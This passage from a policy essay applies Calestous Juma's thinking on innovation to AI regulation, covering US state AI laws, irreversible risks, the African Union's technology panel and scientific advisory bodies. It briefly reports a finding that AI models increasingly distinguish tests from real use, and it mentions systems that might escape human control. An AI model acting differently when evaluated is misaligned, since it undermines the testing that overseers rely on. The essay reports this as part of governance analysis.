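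Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them document risks. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. In February 2025, by their count, the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government institute for AI safety.

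This is close to the most natural reading of Juma's page 252, in which lighter rules come first and bans wait for evidence. Casper and colleagues consider the costs of process rules small, and for AI they are probably right. But their own example of a process rule is the nutrition label, and the dairy industry's use of labelling laws against margarine is a reason for some caution.

Bommasani and 19 co-authors returned to the subject in *Science* in July 2025. They acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they wanted governments to help produce evidence as well as use it. They recommended incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. By then the two groups agreed on most process rules.

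The *Science* paper also discusses "if-then" protocols, in which governments decide in advance what evidence would trigger which response. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help novices make weapons can still agree on what to do if tests show that it does. Such protocols would partly answer Thierer, because governments would set the threshold before anyone knows which products will reach it. But they work only if governments get the evidence before the harm occurs.

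### Do the new state laws provide continuous assessment?

Eight of the *Science* authors had also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety bill the year before, saying that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

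New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

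These laws settle who must report AI incidents, what counts as one, and who needs to know, all of which the *Science* paper had identified as unresolved. Unlike the margarine laws, they place the burden on the largest companies and spare small rivals.

SB 53 and Illinois's audit requirement provide only part of the continuous assessment Juma wanted. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, as matters such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone, so a chatbot that often gives poor medical advice would not qualify. Developers also report on themselves. Illinois's audits should help with this, but they happen only once a year, while companies release new models every few months.

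The larger gap is between collecting evidence and acting on it. The FDA attached reporting duties to an approval that it could withdraw, whereas these state laws don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. An alarming report may lead to public pressure or a new bill, but it doesn't automatically change what a developer may do. The closest thing to a revisable standard is an SB 53 provision that has a state department recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, but these take effect only if legislators adopt them.

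### Harm that nobody can undo

Continuous assessment assumes that society can learn from a harm and then correct the rule. This works for a leaking refrigerator, but it fails if the first serious accident leaves no chance to correct the rule. Juma accepted that synthetic biology and gene editing could have catastrophic results, but he didn't explain how his method should change for them.

Acting early is also difficult. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, discusses a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what it will do, but expensive to control by the time its effects are clear. If AI advances quickly, regulators could have very little time in which they have both good evidence and real control.

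Two of Juma's own examples, the ozone layer and bioterrorism, suggest a way to extend his method. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and how the prediction led people to look for it. Evidence about a mechanism can therefore justify action before there is evidence of injury. On bioterrorism, Juma and Serageldin told governments to prepare and test contingency plans against the misuse of biotechnology, without requiring that an attack happen first.

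Juma's method could reasonably be amended to require less evidence before regulating when the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse. It could stay as it is for most AI products. For a system that might escape human control or help someone start a pandemic, a regulator could require proof of safety before release, much as the FDA did for genetically engineered salmon. This precaution would have drawbacks, since delaying a medical advance also causes deaths, which are irreversible. But Juma wanted to keep future options open, and an irreversible catastrophe would close them off more permanently than any regulation could.

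### Warnings from people with something to gain

Juma taught readers to ask what an objector stands to lose. This helps explain a controversy, but having a stake doesn't make an objector wrong. The dairy industry had selfish reasons to call margarine unhealthy. But for much of the twentieth century, many margarines contained partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, and in 2015 the FDA decided that these oils were no longer generally recognised as safe. That finding depended on research into the fats, which neither the dairy industry's lobbying nor laws requiring margarine to be dyed pink could replace.

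The same applies to those who want less regulation. Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article on evidence-based policy because five of its 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties, but the argument must still be judged on its merits. The 2025 *Science* paper listed its authors' interests.

AI is unusual because many of the most serious warnings come from the people building it. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. The incumbents Juma described exaggerated the dangers of other people's products. A developer that warns about its own product seems to be speaking against its interest, which is some reason to believe the warning.

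It isn't a decisive reason, because warnings can also make a product sound powerful or encourage rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose any specific proposal. A regulator could therefore give more weight to warnings from developers that release their test results, let outsiders check the results and support rules that would cost the developers money. Hubinger's two judgements are consistent, since current models can be fairly safe while later ones are not. Incident reports on today's models couldn't show whether he is right about the next decade.

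## Scientific advice to governments

Regulators can follow the evidence only if someone gathers it and explains it to decision-makers. In *The New Harvest*, Juma complained that no African head of state had a chief scientific adviser and that policy decisions were too often political, whatever the science showed. Rwanda had come close some years earlier. Sir David King, formerly Britain's chief scientific adviser, held the title of adviser to President Paul Kagame while based in Oxford, according to an editor's note on an article by Nordling, a journalist who covers African science.

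### What advisers are for

Juma wanted advisers to follow research around the world and tell leaders which technologies were coming, so that a government could train people and prepare rules before it had to decide. Leaders could then adopt a technology "when and where it makes sense to do so". Because the evidence would still be incomplete, advisers could also help with the continuous assessment he wanted from regulators.

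Juma thought scientific advice had to reach the president or prime minister because new technologies involve several ministries. Roads matter to farmers, for example, but the ministry that builds them may care more about connecting cities. Malawi dealt with the problem by putting its president in charge of agriculture. He traced many African cabinet structures to colonial governments, which had designed them to control people rather than to transform economies.

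Advice is of little use to a leader who won't decide. At the end of *Innovation and Its Enemies*, in a passage Cochrane quotes, Juma predicted that leaders would increasingly have to "take decisions in the face of uncertainty and amid controversy". He wanted them to be adaptive and keep learning. Being decisive can conflict with being adaptive, because opponents can easily accuse leaders of weakness when they change course. It helps if leaders announce at the start what evidence would change their decision, as in the if-then protocols for AI.

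### Academies and advisers' offices

Juma wanted governments to get advice from independent academies of science, technology and engineering, and from an office led by a chief adviser within the executive.

An academy can choose its own subjects, draw on many disciplines and publish conclusions that a government would rather not hear, but ministers don't have to invite it to the meetings where they make decisions. Isoun, a former Nigerian science minister, observed that few developing countries have an academy with strong connections to government. In 2015 Juma counted 16 African countries with national academies. Only South Africa had one devoted to engineering, although the continent needed more than $93 billion a year for infrastructure. Most other countries honoured engineers through their science academies, which tended to judge them by their publications rather than by what they had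 built.

An adviser who works near the leader knows which decisions are coming and can answer the same day. But the adviser also depends on the leader, who can ignore the adviser or appoint someone more agreeable. As safeguards, Juma wanted the adviser's office to have a legal mandate to advise the highest levels of government, a separate budget with money for policy research, and access to information from academies and international networks as well as from ministries. He also wanted the office only to advise and to leave running programmes to others.

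Scientists employed by governments need protection. Nordling mentions Turton, a South African water researcher who left his post at a state research council after a dispute over a talk he planned to give on the country's water quality.

Juma also proposed a committee for Africa's regional economic blocs, with members from government, industry, universities and civil society serving fixed terms. He wanted the advisory process to be transparent, accountable to the public and able to gauge public opinion. Gauging opinion is a weaker form of participation than the shared decisions he recommended elsewhere. He didn't explain how an adviser could answer to the public while giving a president confidential advice. One solution would be to publish the evidence and keep only the discussion of options private.

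A more serious problem is that Juma wanted the director of the regional office to advise the bloc's leaders on science and technology while also representing the office to other organisations as a "promoter" of both. The second role would make it harder for the director to advise leaders to delay a technology.

Juma also wanted scientific advice above the national level. Chege reported that Juma gave a keynote speech at an African Union summit in January 2007 and urged the presidents to set up a joint council on science, technology and innovation. *Exponential Innovation and Human Rights* (2018), a working paper that Harvard issued two months after his death, called for stronger science advice in the United Nations Secretariat. Juma thought that UN negotiations still relied on an old idea of "technology transfer", and he wanted emerging economies to depend less on a one-way flow of knowledge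 from industrialised countries. He argued that better advice would make debates about innovation and human rights more constructive.

The UN had already tried something similar in 2014, when Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon set up a Scientific Advisory Board chaired by the head of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. In its summary report, the board urged decision-makers to use science more (IISD, 2016). A newer board now advises UN leaders on scientific breakthroughs with help from a global network of institutions, according to INGSA's *UN Secretary General's Science Advisory Board and Network*.

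### The African Union's panel on emerging technologies

Juma helped to lead one advisory body himself. In January 2016 African heads of state told the NEPAD Agency, the African Union's development arm, to arrange expert advice on new technologies. That December Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, who chaired the African Union Commission, appointed ten experts to the High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET). The NEPAD Agency (2016) announced Juma and Yaye Kène Gassama Dia, a professor in Dakar, as co-chairs. The other members included the head of Egypt's agricultural genetic engineering institute, a professor of public health and a Nigerian systems engineer. All ten worked at universities, research institutes or academies, so the panel lacked the industry and civil society members that Juma had wanted on his regional committees.

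Under terms of reference published by the agency, now called AUDA-NEPAD, APET is supposed to identify promising technologies, provide evidence on their benefits and harms, and suggest how African countries could regulate them jointly. It also considers the possible consequences of not adopting a technology, a question Juma had pressed for years. A single government can ask for advice if the matter affects regional cooperation. Staff from AUDA-NEPAD and the Commission help with the research and writing, but the panel reaches its own conclusions. The Commission's chair then passes the reports to the heads of state. APET combines Juma's two channels, since its experts come from outside government but rely on officials for staff and access to leaders.

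The panel chose ten priority technologies, including AI, and reported first on three of them: gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, such as malaria-carrying mosquitoes), drones for farming, and small local electricity grids. According to AUDA-NEPAD, heads of state endorsed the recommendations at their January 2018 summit, weeks after Juma's death and little more than a year after the panel was appointed.

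This was quick, but an endorsement at a summit doesn't commit any country to act. That September, Gassama said the agency's work on the recommendations was improving member states' knowledge, according to the NEPAD Agency's *APET endorse executive programme on innovation, emerging technologies*. She did not cite a law or programme that a government had changed, and the agency has an interest in presenting its own panel as a success.

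At the same meeting, the panel approved the Calestous Juma Executive Dialogues, which train officials to assess new technologies. The dialogues address Juma's complaint that most civil servants lacked the capacity for policy analysis. They began in December 2018 and bring together permanent secretaries, members of parliament, regulators and others, usually for three days. The achievements section of AUDA-NEPAD's *Background of the Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue (CJED)* mostly describes APET's reports. It gives no figures for how many officials have attended and no example of a decision that the training changed. Money was a concern before the programme began, when Gassama asked the African Union to help pay for it.

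### Did APET shape the continental AI strategy?

APET decided to study AI in September 2018. APET's *AI for Africa* (2021) is dated August 2021, but AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future* puts its release in February 2023. If both dates are right, the report went unreleased for a year and a half, during which ChatGPT came out.

The report recommended AI policies in at least 30 African countries within five years and a centre of excellence in every country by 2030. It suggested training 400 Africans to doctoral level in AI and related fields, and warned governments against copying rules written in richer countries. But it missed some of what African governments were already doing. The panel credited only Kenya with a task force on a national AI strategy, although Mauritius had published a strategy in 2018.

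APET was less careful about danger. It called for safety and privacy rules, but it treated the fear that AI could become uncontrollable as a misperception that ignored the technology's benefits. It added that machines with general human abilities would take some time to arrive, but that delay is a reason to prepare for the danger rather than dismiss it. The panel's job was to help Africa harness new technologies, so it may have faced the difficulty Juma described of advising on a technology while also promoting it.

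APET then set out to write the African Union's AI strategy itself. It gathered experts in Dakar and Kigali, and brought them to Addis Ababa in August 2023 to finish the draft. By February 2024 the document had a more modest title, which described it as a roadmap "contributing towards" a continental strategy (AUDA-NEPAD, 2024).

By then, another part of the African Union, the Commission's infrastructure and energy department, was writing the official strategy with technical support from UNESCO. Communications ministers had asked for a working group on AI in 2019, and they approved a framework for a strategy in November 2023. The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in July 2024.

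APET had a way to influence the strategy, because AUDA-NEPAD experts sat on the task force that guided it. The acknowledgements name three of the agency's staff, including Lukovi Seke, who had helped to draft APET's 2021 report. None of the panel's own members is among the named contributors. The strategy summarises the APET report alongside other earlier initiatives, including work by the African Development Bank. Both documents emphasise skills, data, infrastructure and partnerships, but so do most national AI strategies.

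The documents therefore show that people connected with APET contributed to the strategy, but not that the panel changed the strategy's recommendations. Showing that would require drafts or minutes that trace a proposal from APET into the final text.

The African Union also planned a new AI advisory board for 2025 or 2026. Its tasks would include research and technical assistance, which overlap with APET's work. Meanwhile, AUDA-NEPAD produced an *AI Roadmap for Africa* for 2025 to 2030, the same years the official strategy covers. Juma had wanted high-level advice partly because separate ministries failed to coordinate, and the panel he co-chaired ran into the same problem.

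In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect the strategy to guide countries that are writing their own AI rules, though it doesn't bind them. The African Union plans its first full review of progress for 2027.

### Three sources of advice on AI

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the current body closest to Juma's academy. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list that the Secretary-General proposed, over the objection of the United States. Members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel assesses existing research and has no right to inspect companies' models or records. Its main task is to write an annual summary report, and the first was due for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly asked for reports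 that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and no government has to act on them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar purpose but a different origin. Britain commissioned the series after hosting a summit on AI safety in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The writers worked mainly from published research and found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. They deliberately made no policy recommendations.

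Britain's AI Security Institute is more like Juma's office inside the executive. It is part of the government's science and technology department, which appoints its leaders. Its staff test advanced models, some before release. It has much better access than the other two bodies, but that access has depended on voluntary agreements with the companies. The institute has published test results, research on methods and, in December 2025, a report on trends in what the models can do. It is not a regulator and can't stop a release, and ministers don't have to follow its advice.

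Juma's two channels work better together than either would alone. The institute can examine models that the UN panel will never see, and the panel can speak for countries that have no testing institute. The international bodies also draw on a wide range of expertise. But citizens have almost no part in any of the three bodies, and the British government set up its institute without the legal mandate that Juma considered necessary.

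### Who controls the information

Juma assumed that an adviser could get credible information from academies, ministries and foreign networks. This was reasonable for crops, which a university can grow itself. But an advanced AI model runs on its developer's computers, and few universities could afford to build one. The developer can decide which version outsiders test, how long they test it, and what they may publish, and testers who depend on the company's goodwill have a reason to soften their criticism.

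A legal right of access would help advisers. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, to evaluate the models itself. Advisers would still need computing power and staff who understand the results, and AI companies can usually pay such people more. Juma's separate research budget therefore matters more for AI than it did for agriculture and would have to be much larger.

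### Advice that leaders ignore

Even well-informed advisers can't make a government act. In 1980 the Lagos Plan of Action, an African development plan, recommended that countries spend 1% of their national income on science and technology, as APET recounts. In February 2026 scientists on a fellowship named after Juma were still calling for this target to be met. According to the SFA Foundation's *Calestous Juma Fellows call for research and development reforms* (2026), many African countries spend only about 0.3% to 0.4%. One fellow described institutions that faced high import taxes on donated scientific equipment.

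African leaders have had this advice for 46 years. Juma thought people were too quick to blame a lack of political will, because much of the problem lay in taxes and revenue, which science ministries don't control. Finance ministries were reluctant to grant exemptions that would cost them money. This supports his case for advising the president rather than a science minister, but the president also has to want the advice. Nordling thought chief scientific advisers could save Africa's presidents some trouble "if only they promise to listen".

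A law can require a government to respond to scientific advice, even though it can't make leaders listen. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to respond in Parliament to its climate advisers' progress reports. Ministers may still reject the advice, as elected leaders should be able to, but they must do so publicly. None of the three AI bodies can require such a reply.
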